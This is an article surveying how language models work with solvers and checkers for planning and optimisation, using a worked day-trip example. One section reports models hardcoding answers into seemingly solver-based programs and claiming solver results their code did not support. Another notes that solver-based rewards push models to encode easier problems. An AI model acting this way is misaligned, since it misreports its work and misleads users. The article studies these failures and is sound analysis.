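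To test whether models can identify the right values without also having to write the surrounding code, Shao and colleagues replaced the values in reference encodings with blanks and asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to fill them in. Both models were right more than 90% of the time on TravelPlanner. On the ChinaTravel values that had to be inferred, accuracy fell to 76% for DeepSeek-V3 and 53% for GPT-4o.

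The models had even more trouble with the code itself when a request combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. With specific values masked, their constraint structures matched the reference 93% of the time when the structure was familiar, but 12% when it was new. New structures made up 84% of the cases, so about a quarter of all structures matched. For constraints built from a single concept, DeepSeek-V3 matched 63.9% and GPT-4o matched 46.5%. For constraints that combined two to five concepts, neither model exceeded 9.1%.

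These low figures probably overstate the problem, because the test compared the form of the code and a programmer can write the same requirement in several ways. Translation was also only one of the pipeline's difficulties. Even with reference encodings, DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate on the survey requests rose only from 23.3% to 31.6%.

### Newer models on vague and precise requests

ChinaTravel's pipeline remains unreliable on free-form requests, even with a newer model. When Qu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 on their 219 requests from Trip.com customers, it delivered a plan for only 1.82% of them, or about four requests. GPT-5.4 delivered a plan for 89.35% when it planned directly. They report extensive prompt engineering and ample retries, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the pipeline's result, though it might have explained their earlier results with GPT-4o.

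These figures cover the whole pipeline, but Qu and colleagues trace the failures mainly to vague wishes that became rigid constraints. One encoding required a hotel named exactly "Jiuzhaigou", which is the name of a scenic area. The database had hotels there, but under longer names such as "InterContinental Resort Jiuzhaigou Paradise", so none matched. Another customer wanted to spend the night on a train. The encoding accepted only trains that either left at 23:00 or later or arrived by 06:00, which ruled out a train from 20:00 to 08:00. It would also have accepted a train that left at 23:00 and arrived half an hour later.

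Current models do much better when the description is precise. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 combinatorial problems with exact specifications of the input and output. The models wrote either their own search program in Python or constraints for the solver CP-SAT, using its Python interface or MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. Each program then ran on many versions of its problem, with a limit of 256 seconds.

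| Model and form of program | Correct, out of all runs | Correct, out of solutions returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, own search in Python | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, CP-SAT through Python | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, own search in Python | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CP-SAT through Python | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 54.4% | 92.5% |

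Both CP-SAT versions use the same solver, so the difference between them comes from how well the models write each language. Python programs gave more correct answers overall. MiniZinc programs more often returned nothing, but the solutions they did return were more likely to be correct. In either language, about one in ten returned solutions was wrong, and the user would have had no warning.

Wang and colleagues also found that asking for a fast program could make the encoding worse. Of the solutions DeepSeek-V3.2 returned through the Python interface, 83.9% were correct without such a prompt and 67.8% with it. One cause was that models added limits on the variables without checking that the limits were valid. The typical gain in speed was at most 12%. A translator should therefore state the constraints and leave the search to the solver.

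### Learning from what the solver returns

Running an encoding produces much more information than a syntax check. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the feedback as an execution trace, which can include crashes, the solver's status, the values it chose and the resulting score. A model can use this trace to revise the encoding. For example, if the solver returns a cost of minus 12 euros for a day trip, the cost formula is clearly wrong.

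*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of revision on 2,634 optimisation problems from nine benchmarks. Its system, OptiCycle, lets a model write part of a program, run it, read the result and continue, while Python keeps earlier variables in memory. OptiCycle raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 46.5% to 65.2%. A variant called OptiState also keeps a written list of the problem's sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints, which the model can revise. It reached 67.5% but used 84% more tokens.

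The gains were smaller for stronger models. OptiCycle added about six percentage points for each of the two 27-billion-parameter models, and the best result with either system was 73.3%. Luo and colleagues tested only Qwen models of up to that size, so frontier models may do better. But execution feedback has a basic limit, because a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The benchmarks can also miss such errors because they grade the final objective value. If an encoding of the day trip leaves out the tower's opening hours, its best score is still 10, so a grader that checks only the score will mark it correct.

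The same limit matters more when solver feedback trains a model. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write PDDL without human-written examples, rewarding it when a planner could solve what it wrote. This reward favors making the problem easier. If the model changes "deliver every package" to "deliver one package", the planner is more likely to succeed.

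Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by having one model perform three jobs: writing the PDDL, predicting whether the planner will succeed, and repairing failures. The prediction helps to guide the training. They prove a bound on its average error as a measure of whether the translation is correct:

average of |*s* − *C*| ≤ ε + δ

*s* is the predicted score, and *C* is 1 for a correct translation and 0 for an incorrect one. The term δ is the error in predicting the planner's success, and ε is how often the planner's success and the translation's correctness do not match. Better predictions reduce δ but not ε, which includes every incorrect translation that the planner can solve.

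The trained model solved an average of 70.8% of problems across four PlanBench domains, compared with 35.5% for an older pipeline using GPT-4o. Only 66.3% were both solved and faithful to the original task. About 6.4% of the solved problems were therefore unfaithful, which matches the rate of "semantic drift" that Zhang and colleagues report. Results on everyday planning were weaker, at 48% for trips and 40% for calendars.

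An agent that checks its plan against the original description can catch some of these errors. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model tools to edit PDDL files, check their syntax and run a planner. The model chooses which tool to use next, for up to 50 steps. It can also send the finished plan to a second agent, which receives the plain-language description but not the PDDL. In a task about sorting rings on pegs, the second agent can detect that the plan moves a ring from underneath another one. The model then adds the missing rule to the PDDL.

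PDDLCoder produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 test problems, compared with up to 45.3% for adaptations of earlier translation methods and 74.5% for direct planning. Laule and colleagues tested the plans in simulators that PDDLCoder could not access while writing the PDDL, so encoding an easier version of the task would not have raised its score. The test was still narrow, because three of its four domains were standard planning problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, whose rules a language model probably already knows, and none of the problems involved budgets or opening hours.

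### Models that solve the problem themselves

A language model may solve the problem itself and write the answer into a program that looks like an encoding. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examined 2,000 attempts by three open reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. In 85% of the attempts, the model's reasoning included work that the solver should have done, such as trying values and ruling them out. For the day trip, that would mean choosing the garden, the gallery and the tower before writing any code.

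Usually this wasted effort but did no harm, because the program then computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning. Only 47 simply printed the answer, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of those, all in Python for one meeting-planning benchmark.

Hardcoding is rare, but an ordinary test can miss it. When the model had worked out the correct answer, all 26 hardcoded programs passed. When the model's reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs gave a correct answer, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search. A hardcoded program is also useless if the data changes, because it will print the same plan even if the tower starts closing at 15:30.

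Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the values in a problem with placeholders, and giving the program the actual values only when it ran, eliminated 97% of the behaviour without any loss of accuracy. A model that sees "budget" instead of "30 euros" can still write the constraint, but it has no numbers to calculate with. The same program can also be reused for a visitor who has 50 euros.

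Models sometimes report a solver result without running the solver. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found cases where models claimed one statement followed from or contradicted another, but their code, once executed, supported neither conclusion. A planning system should therefore run the program itself and read the result instead of relying on the model's account.

### Checking an encoding before using its plans

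Translating the encoding back into ordinary language lets the user check it. *U-Define* (2026) does this for hard constraints. A language model translates the user's rules into temporal logic and then into the input of a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies such rules. *U-Define* then restates the result in plain words for the user to confirm. The customer who wanted a night train would probably object to "the train must leave at 23:00 or later, or arrive by 06:00". The model that writes this restatement should receive only the encoding. If it also receives the original request, it may restate that request instead of the encoding, and the user could miss the mistake.

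People are less likely to notice that something is missing from a restatement, so the developer should also test the encoding on plans known to be good and bad. The encoding of the day trip should accept the garden at 10:00, the gallery at 12:30 and the tower at 15:00. It should reject the tower at 10:00, the garden at 11:30 and the gallery at 14:00. The second plan costs the same and also ends at 16:00, and the only rule it breaks is that the tower is closed at 10:00, so an encoding that accepts it must be missing the tower's opening hours. Testing good plans can expose rules that are too strict, as a test with the 20:00 to 08:00 train would have done for the night-train rule.

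*VeriSimpl* (2026) automates a similar test. It has a language model write up to ten candidate programs, simplifies the problem, and compares the solver's results with the model's own answers based on the original description. The simplified cases are easier for the model to reason about, so a disagreement can reveal a subtle error in a program. But if the model misinterprets the description in the same way when writing the program and when answering, the results will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

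Counting the requirements before and after translation is the most direct protection against constraint dropping. *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) includes a check that each rule has at least one mathematical constraint and that this constraint appears in the code. If a rule has no constraint, the check fails and reports which rule. In a repair loop, this check should run after every round. Tracing each constraint back to the user's words, the database or a general rule such as travel time also helps, because a constraint with no source may be the model's invention. However, counting cannot detect a wrong value, such as "Sichuan cuisine" for the trip to Wuhan, because the number of constraints is still correct.

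All of these checks can miss a requirement that nobody mentioned, but users may reveal it later when they correct a plan. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer whose encoding omits the requirement that each machine have a motor. The solver recommends building three machines and no motors, and the user changes this to two of each. Many rules could explain that correction. TACIT has a language model suggest rules that make sense in context, such as "at least as many motors as machines", and uses optimisation to test them against the corrections collected so far. It repaired 78.9% of 38 faulty formulations, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. The method needs several corrections to the same kind of plan, so it is better suited to repeated planning, such as a factory's weekly schedule, than to one-off plans such as a honeymoon.

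## Turning stated and unstated preferences into an objective

Even with the hard constraints encoded perfectly, the day trip has 11 feasible plans. Choosing among them requires an objective, and people rarely supply one. They say that they would love to see the museum, that the tower would be nice, or that they don't want to spend too much. A system has to turn such remarks into numbers, which determine the plan it returns.

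### Ways to compare feasible plans

A sum of scores, as in the day trip, suits a language model because the model can score places one at a time. But adding scores treats the value of a visit as independent of the rest of the plan. A visitor who enjoys one art museum may not want a second on the same afternoon, and separate scores can't represent that.

When a person cares about several quantities, such as enjoyment and money, a weighted sum combines them. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes this form and its main alternatives. For the day trip, the objective could be to maximise:

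score − *w* × cost in euros

The weight *w* is how many points a euro is worth. At *w* = 0.2, the best plan is still the garden, the gallery and the tower. At 0.3, it is the garden and the gallery, which score 6 and cost 12 euros. The right weight also depends on the units. If the database lists prices in cents and the weight stays at 0.3, the best plan is the free garden alone.

A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, avoids exchange rates. The solver optimises the most important quantity first and uses the next one only to choose among plans that tie. The results can be extreme: if cost comes first in the day trip, the visitor spends nothing and sees only the garden. Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, gives a larger example with 449 orders and 284 couriers. Putting pickup delay first reduced it to zero but left 2,034 minutes of total delivery delay.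 Equal weights gave 4 minutes of pickup delay and 368 of delivery delay. The company's solver doesn't guarantee optimal results, so there may be an assignment with no pickup delay and less delivery delay than it found. Even so, a strict order would allow almost any delivery delay to avoid those 4 minutes.

Pareto comparison leaves the exchange rate to the user. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal plans are those that no feasible plan dominates. The day trip has four:

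| Plan | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 2 | €0 |
| Garden, gallery | 6 | €12 |
| Museum, garden | 7 | €18 |
| Garden, gallery, tower | 10 | €27 |

The museum and the gallery score 9 for 30 euros, so the last plan in the table dominates them. A visitor can easily choose from four plans, but the three-objective test problems in Ceyhan's experiments averaged about 4,900 Pareto-optimal outcomes.

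A weighted sum can never select the plan with the museum and the garden. That plan beats the garden and the gallery only if *w* is below 1/6, and it beats the three-stop plan only if *w* is above 1/3. Ceyhan explains that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal plans whenever the choices are discrete. Limiting one quantity can recover them. For example, "the best day for at most 20 euros" gives the museum and the garden.

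The user can also name a target, and the solver looks for a plan close to it. In one of Ceyhan's examples, a user asks for a delivery time "somewhere around 30 minutes". The system returns a 34-minute option costing 25,000 euros, although a 30-minute option exists for 100,000. This would have been the wrong answer if the user had meant 30 minutes as a limit.

The language model therefore has to choose the form of the objective as well as the numbers, and it can get the form wrong. In the courier problem, a user asked Ceyhan's system to minimise delivery delay. The model gave delay a weight of 0.8 instead of putting it first, which resulted in a delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked for the minimum achievable delay, the model repeated the same weights. After a second request, it raised the weight to 0.9, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes. The model used a strict order of priority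 only after the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name. That didn't reduce the delay any further, so the mistake made little difference here, but most users would not know to ask for that method.

### Preferences as penalties

Weighted MaxSAT expresses preferences as penalties. The solver has to:

minimise *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, while meeting every hard constraint

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the plan violates preference *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that preference. In the day trip, the weights are the four scores. The best plan skips only the museum, for a penalty of 5. A plan that visits the museum and the gallery skips the garden and the tower, for a penalty of 6. The weights add up to 15, so a penalty of 5 is the same as a score of 10.

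If the museum's weight varies, the three-stop plan's penalty equals that weight, while the museum-and-gallery plan's penalty stays at 6. The museum-and-gallery plan therefore becomes the best one once the weight exceeds 6. At exactly 6 the two plans tie, and the solver may return either. Raising the weight from 5 to 7 changes most of the day, and raising it further, even to 70, has no effect on the plan.

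Penalties can also express a strict priority if each weight is greater than the sum of all the lower ones. A weight of 11 would put the museum first whatever the constraints, because the other three weights add up to 10. A penalty can also apply to a combination. For the visitor who doesn't want two art museums in one day, the encoding can include the soft clause "not the museum or not the gallery".

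### How well language models write MaxSAT

Orvalho and colleagues tested whether language models can write such encodings from plain-language descriptions. They used 25 problems from each of three families. Maximum independent set involves picking as many points in a network as possible without picking two that are linked. Scheduling involves assigning start times to jobs, and set cover involves picking sets that together contain every required item. Each problem had one version without preferences and three with them, for a total of 300 instances.

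Four models tried five methods. In three, they answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or wrote a Python program that could not use a solver. In the two MaxSAT methods, they wrote a program that called the exact solver RC2, either immediately or after drafting a plan of the variables, constraints and preferences. An answer counted as correct only if it met every hard constraint and reached the best objective value under a reference encoding. Any optimal answer could pass, however the model encoded the problem.

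| Accepted answers | Direct | Step by step | Python, no solver | MaxSAT | MaxSAT, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4% | 11% | 36% | 56% |
| Independent set, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2% | 13% | 32% | 51% |
| Scheduling, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1% | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| Scheduling, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 41% | 56% |
| Set cover, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 36% | 46% | 79% | 87% |
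| Set cover, GPT-5.5 | 29% | 33% | 45% | 76% | 82% |

The solver made a large difference in every family, but the near-zero rates without code probably understate what these models can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks without tools, although any valid plan counted there. In this test it solved no scheduling problem directly, even without preferences, and the one the paper prints is small enough to work out by hand. The direct prompt asked only for the formatted answer, which may have discouraged the models from working through the problem.

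Drafting a plan first helped both of these models in every family, but it often hurt the two smaller open models. Qwen3-Coder's rate on scheduling fell from 22% to 4%, and Llama 3.3's on set cover fell from 62% to 45%. Orvalho and colleagues suggest that errors in the plan carried over into the code.

Adding preferences lowered the rates sharply, even for the best method:

| MaxSAT, plan first | No preferences | Version p1 | Version p2 | Version p3 |
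|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| Independent set, GPT-5.5 | 96% | 72% | 28% | 8% |
| Scheduling, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 56% | 48% | 36% |
| Scheduling, GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 20% | 20% |
| Set cover, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Set cover, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 72% | 68% |

Gemini's 59% on scheduling is thus an average of 96% without preferences and about 47% with them. The drop was even larger without a solver. Gemini's Python programs solved 56% of the scheduling problems without preferences and none with them. Each figure in the table covers 25 problems, so a difference of 4 points is a single problem. The paper doesn't define the three preference versions, so it's hard to know why GPT-5.5 did much better on one than on the others.

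Because RC2 is exact, most of the drop probably comes from incorrect encodings of the preferences. The rates may also be slightly too high. Models could revise their programs up to five times, and Orvalho and colleagues say the feedback never included results from the reference encoding. But they also say the revisions continued until the answer was feasible and optimal. If so, the models received a signal to stop that an ordinary user could not give.

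### Six jobs by hand

The six-job schedule with an impossible deadline comes from the same paper. Each job takes one slot on the machine, with slots numbered 0 to 7. The paper prints the schedule that GPT-5.5's MaxSAT program returned. The last column gives another schedule with the same penalty.

| Job | Must follow | Preferred latest slot | Priority | Printed schedule | Earlier schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
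| 0 | Job 5 | 4 | High | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Jobs 2 and 3 | 0 | High | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | – | 5 | High | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | – | 2 | Medium | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Job 5 | 3 | Medium | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | – | 3 | Medium | 2 | 0 |

Every schedule incurs the penalty for missing job 1's deadline, and the printed schedule meets the other five deadlines, so it is optimal. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, it put job 1 in slot 2 and job 2 in slot 5, which broke a hard constraint and still missed job 1's deadline.

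When several schedules tie for the lowest penalty, the solver should also return the lexicographically earliest, comparing the slot of job 0 first, then that of job 1, and so on. A check by hand shows that the printed schedule doesn't follow this rule. Job 0 must come after job 5, so its earliest slot is 1, with job 5 in slot 0.

Job 1's earliest slot is then 5. Jobs 0, 3, 4 and 5 must run by slot 4 to meet their deadlines, and job 2 must run before job 1, so running job 1 by slot 4 would require fitting six jobs into five slots. With job 1 in slot 5, job 3 must take slot 2 and job 4 must take slot 3, which leaves slot 4 for job 2.

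Orvalho and colleagues' test would not detect the difference, because it accepts any schedule with the lowest penalty. The user stated the tie-break as a preference, but the printed answer does not follow it. To enforce the tie-break, the program could find the lowest penalty, hold the penalty at that value, and then minimise each job's slot in turn.

Job 1 receives the same penalty in slot 5 as in slot 7, because the penalty depends only on whether the job meets its deadline. A user who wants the job to run as early as possible needs a penalty that grows with each slot of delay.

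### Preferences inferred from reviews

Some systems estimate preferences that the user never states. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, a different team from ChinaTravel's, infer them from a person's past reviews on Google. A language model reads 25 substantial reviews by each user and lists what the user liked and disliked about each attraction. It removes passing factors such as the weather and keeps the top five likes and the top five dislikes. Each attraction then receives a score:

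score = 10 × (liked features it has) + 20 × (disliked features it lacks)

The team chose 10 and 20 because a bad experience often matters more than missing a good one, but they give no data for the ratio. Oddly, an attraction whose reviews mention none of the ten features scores 100 and beats one with all five likes and three of the dislikes, which scores 90.

The solver minimises the total cost minus the budget, minus the sum of the attraction scores. The budget is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice of plan. Adding dollars and points makes one point worth one dollar. In the model as printed, this exchange rate has no effect either, because attractions are free and only attractions have scores. The solver can pick the cheapest suitable flights, hotel and meals separately from the highest-scoring attractions. If attractions charged for entry, one more liked feature would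 justify a ticket costing up to 10 dollars more.

On 1,000 test requests, the system met all the stated constraints 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o planning directly. To test the inferred preferences, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of plans against a profile of the user. The judge preferred the system's plans more often when the system included the steps that used the reviews. But the profile came from the same likes and dislikes used in the objective, so the test shows that the solver followed the inferred preferences, not that the inferences were right. No reviewer saw the plans, and Shao and colleagues say that human evaluation is still essential.

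### Scores set through conversation

A system can also ask users for their preferences. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a trip planner in which GPT-4 suggests places and the user chooses candidates. The user then describes the kind of day they want, and GPT-4 gives each candidate a preference score from 0 to 10 and a visit length. Google Maps supplies the walking times, the user sets a time limit, and the solver Gurobi finds the route. The user can revise the description and run the solver again.

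The objective is the sum of the scores minus 0.1 times the total time. If the time is in hours, like the visit lengths, a full eight-hour day lowers the objective by 0.8 points. Time therefore mostly matters when routes have nearly equal scores, as the designers intended.

The visit lengths affect which plans are feasible. If a model set the museum visit in the day trip to one hour instead of two, the visitor could see the museum, the garden and the gallery for exactly 30 euros. This plan would score 11 and replace the current best one. A user who checked only the preference scores would not see why the plan had changed.

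Twelve people planned days in cities they had never visited. They used two versions of LAPPI, one with a single language model and one with two, and a combination of Google Maps, Google Search and ChatGPT. They found planning with LAPPI easier and more efficient, were more confident in the result, and felt that the suggested places matched their preferences better. But their ratings of how well the final plan reflected their preferences did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.174). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, and people may also be good at expressing their own preferences when they plan by hand.

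LAPPI's clearest advantage was keeping to the time limit, which all 24 of its plans did, compared with 8 of the 12 that people made with the ordinary tools. Its routes earned average scores of about 37 to 39, while GPT-4 averaged 28 when it chose routes for the same problems. Those scores were based on GPT-4's own estimates of each user's preferences, so they measure the quality of the search, not the accuracy of the estimates.

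### Whether the weights reflect the user

A weight can come from the user, the designer, or the language model's general idea of what people like. A weight that comes from the model is easy to mistake for one that comes from the user. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) tested this by deleting the user's description from the prompt. Its system chooses flights, headphones or exam timetables from a long list. In one version, a model proposes weights, checks which option wins and revises the weights. In the other, the model compares small batches of options and picks a winner from each.

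For Llama 3.3, the description improved the batch version on all four datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now old model, most results were about the same with or without the description. The model apparently chose flights by a general standard of quality. Developers can run this test on their own systems by deleting part of the description. If removing "I hate early starts" doesn't change the weights, the weights don't reflect the user.

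The user's description can also be too vague for anyone to apply. Jovine and colleagues gave the same descriptions to four other people, whose first choices were often not on the original person's list of best options.

Sometimes no set of weights would work well. Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each dataset and counted how often the highest-scoring option was among the person's top picks. This happened 33.6% of the time for one set of flights but only 0.15% of the time for exam timetables, where the instructions ranked the goals in strict tiers. For headphones, the share was 5.5%. It rose to 24.4% when the researchers replaced firm requirements, such as active noise cancellation, with milder preferences, and the version that proposes weights then chose better headphones. A requirement that the user will not trade away should therefore be a hard constraint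 rather than a large weight.

Rewording may also change the weights. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 25 language models that grade text, compared how often each model agreed with itself on repeated and on reworded prompts. It reports that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the models rated how coherent a text was. A rating on a five-point scale has more nearby values to shift to than a yes-or-no answer, and a rating from 0 to 10 has more still. The size of the effect may differ when models weight a traveller's wishes instead of grading text, but in the day trip, a rise of just over one point in the museum's score is enough to change the plan.

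Some changes in the weights don't affect the plan, so it makes more sense to compare plans than weights. A system can reword the request several times, generate weights for each version and find the best plan under each set of weights. If every version leads to the same plan, the differences in the weights don't matter. If the plans differ, the system can ask the user about the difference.

Asking the model for comparisons instead of numbers may make the weights steadier, but calculating them still requires a number. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which is about grading criteria, has a model judge which criterion in each pair is more important. It then assumes a fixed ratio between the more and the less important one and calculates weights from the resulting table. Suppose a model ranks the museum above the tower and the gallery, which tie, and puts the garden last. With a ratio of 1.5,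 which the visitor didn't choose, the standard calculation gives weights of about 33, 24, 24 and 18, and the best plan is the garden, the gallery and the tower. With a ratio of 2, the same judgements give weights of about 40, 23, 23 and 14, and the best plan is the museum and the gallery.

### Confirming weights with pairs of plans

People often find it easier to choose between two plans than to give weights. Suppose the system shows the visitor these two:

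- the museum and the gallery, for 30 euros
- the garden, the gallery and the tower, for 27 euros

If the visitor picks the first, then *a* + *d* > *b* + *c* + *d*, where each letter is now the score of that place. The gallery cancels out, so the museum must be worth more than the garden and the tower together. Ceyhan describes a 1976 method by Zionts and Wallenius that uses such choices to find weights consistent with all the answers so far.

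Comparing well-chosen pairs of plans can make the numbers unnecessary. If extra visits never make the day worse, only three plans can be best: garden, gallery and tower; museum and gallery; or museum and garden. Every other feasible day just leaves out visits from one of these, so two comparisons are enough to find the visitor's favourite. Larger problems need more questions, but the system should still ask only about pairs that could change the final plan, and stop when all the weights that fit the answers lead to the same plan.

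Ceyhan tested a looser form of this, in which the user reacts to one proposed solution at a time in ordinary language. A language model simulated the user, and a hidden formula determined its preferences. The system needed to show only about 5 to 7 solutions, compared with 9 to 25 for two established interactive methods. Its final choice was sometimes as good as theirs, but when the formula was nonlinear, its choices were on average the worst of the three for every type of problem. On problems with three objectives and a linear formula, running more rounds increased the average number of solutions shown from about 6 to 11 and raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 to 9 out of 30.

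Real users may not have the patience for 11 rounds. Ceyhan cites research by Korhonen and Wallenius, who found that people often stop after a few rounds, change their minds about plans they had rejected, and can end up with different choices depending on where they started. A simulated user with a fixed formula does none of this. A practical system should therefore vary which plan it shows first and let the user return to earlier ones.

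Contradictory answers are also useful. Suppose the visitor prefers the museum and gallery to the three-stop plan, prefers the three-stop plan to the museum and garden, and prefers the museum and garden to the museum and gallery. No set of scores can fit all three answers. The visitor may have changed their mind, or the objective may be missing a preference, such as not wanting to see two art collections in one day. The system should ask the visitor which is true before it adjusts the weights.

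## Checking or repairing a plan that the language model drafts

A hybrid planner can also let the language model write the plan and use a program to check or repair it. This avoids having to turn everything the user wants into a constraint or a weight, because the draft already reflects the model's interpretation of the request. The program can test the finished draft and return any errors to the model, block invalid steps while the model is planning, or rearrange the draft with an optimiser.

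### Sending the errors back

In Kambhampati and colleagues' LLM-Modulo design, the language model drafts a plan and a group of checkers, called critics, test it. Each hard critic tests a requirement, such as staying within the budget. Soft critics judge style or preferences and may themselves be language models. A controller turns the objections into a new prompt, and the model drafts again. This loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or after a set number of rounds.

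The feedback to the language model can be just "try again", one error or a full list of errors. A critic can also suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

Suppose the model's first draft of the day trip is the museum, the gallery and the tower. The times work, but the tickets cost 45 euros, so the budget critic rejects the plan for being 15 euros over. The model removes the tower. The museum and the gallery cost exactly 30 euros, so every critic accepts the new plan, and the loop stops with a plan that scores 9. The critics test only whether a plan is feasible, so nothing prompts the model to look for the plan that scores 10.

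An accepted plan can still be wrong if a hard critic is missing or faulty. Without a critic for opening hours, the loop can accept a plan that starts at the tower at 10:00, four hours before the tower opens. Conversion errors can also let a bad plan through. Critics often need the plan in a special format, and LLM-Modulo uses a language model to convert it. If the model copies a start time of 10:00 as 14:00, the critic tests a different plan from the one the visitor receives.

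Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to a full solver partly because critics are easier to combine. A critic can also be a simulator, which suits rules that are hard to state formally. On TravelPlanner, the language model listed the kinds of critic the benchmark needed, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for the hard critics and several commonsense ones.

Their early results depended heavily on the quality of the drafts. With the validator VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics domain, but only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, where the model rarely produced a plausible plan. On TravelPlanner, ten rounds raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass rate to about 4%, roughly six times the earlier best of 0.7%.

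Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, tested a similar loop with VAL and at most five rounds. They added a program that guesses the goal from the planned actions and warns the model if the guess differs from the real goal. On disguised Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 43.3% to 65.5%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 0% to 3.8%. On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4o's reported score rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. In their breakdown of the same method, however, GPT-4o starts at 53.3% and they attribute 14.5 points to the feedback, so the feedback's real benefit may be less than half of the 34-point gain.

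### Why the loop stalls

Shao and colleagues tested the loop on ChinaTravel with a perfect checker, which used the reference encodings to catch every violation that the benchmark tests. Even with ten rounds, GPT-4o passed only five of the 154 requests from student volunteers (3.24%), and DeepSeek-V3 passed four (2.59%). Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B passed none.

After three to five rounds, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were correcting one error or fewer per round. The smaller models corrected more errors per round but also introduced new ones. GPT-4o's plans met all the travellers' own requirements for 66.2% of requests. Its main difficulty was the benchmark's 25 rules about travel, such as using real trains and respecting opening hours. Its plans satisfied 87.2% of these rules on average, but satisfied all of them for only 3.24% of requests.

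Correcting one error can easily create another. Suppose a draft day trip has the garden at 10:00, the tower at 12:30 and the gallery at 14:00. The checker reports that the tower is closed until 14:00, so the model moves the tower to 14:00. The gallery visit would then run from 15:30 to 17:30, ending after the visitor's day is over. If the model moves the gallery back to 14:00, it clashes with the tower. The plan works only if the gallery and the tower swap places, but neither error message includes that fix.

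A search program can try that exchange on its own. Shao and colleagues' own planner adds activities one at a time and backtracks when a constraint fails. With the same reference encodings, it passed 45.4% of the 154 requests using DeepSeek-V3 and 40.9% using GPT-4o. The comparison slightly favours the search, because the loop's prompt had room for only a sample of the places in the database. The loop cost $1.12 per request with GPT-4o, while the search-based planner cost $0.31, including translating the requests itself.

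Newer models may need fewer corrections, but results also depend on the task. An LLM-Modulo loop with GPT-4o did much better on Qu and colleagues' real requests, though the checks were different. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) found a similar pattern outside travel. Feedback made language models much more reliable at allocating resources, but reliability still fell as the number of variables grew.

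### When the checker is a language model

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a system from Google Cloud, used language models for both drafting and checking. One agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants. Another lists the constraints, including unstated ones such as returning to the city of departure. A planner then drafts an itinerary, and a checker gives one of three verdicts:

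- If the plan is valid, the system returns it.
- If the plan is invalid, the planner revises it, using a record of its failed attempts.
- If no valid plan seems possible with the information found so far, an adviser suggests a new search, for example for hotels in a different city.

The checker can catch problems that nobody has written a rule for, but its approval does not guarantee that a plan is valid. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 35.0% of TravelPlanner's test requests, compared with 19.5% for a standard agent that searches and then plans.

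On the 180 validation requests, one round of checking raised the pass rate from 20.6% to 29.4%, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. Allowing up to five new searches then raised the pass rate from 31.1% to 44.4%. Many drafts had therefore failed because the model lacked the right options, which more checking of the same draft could not have supplied.

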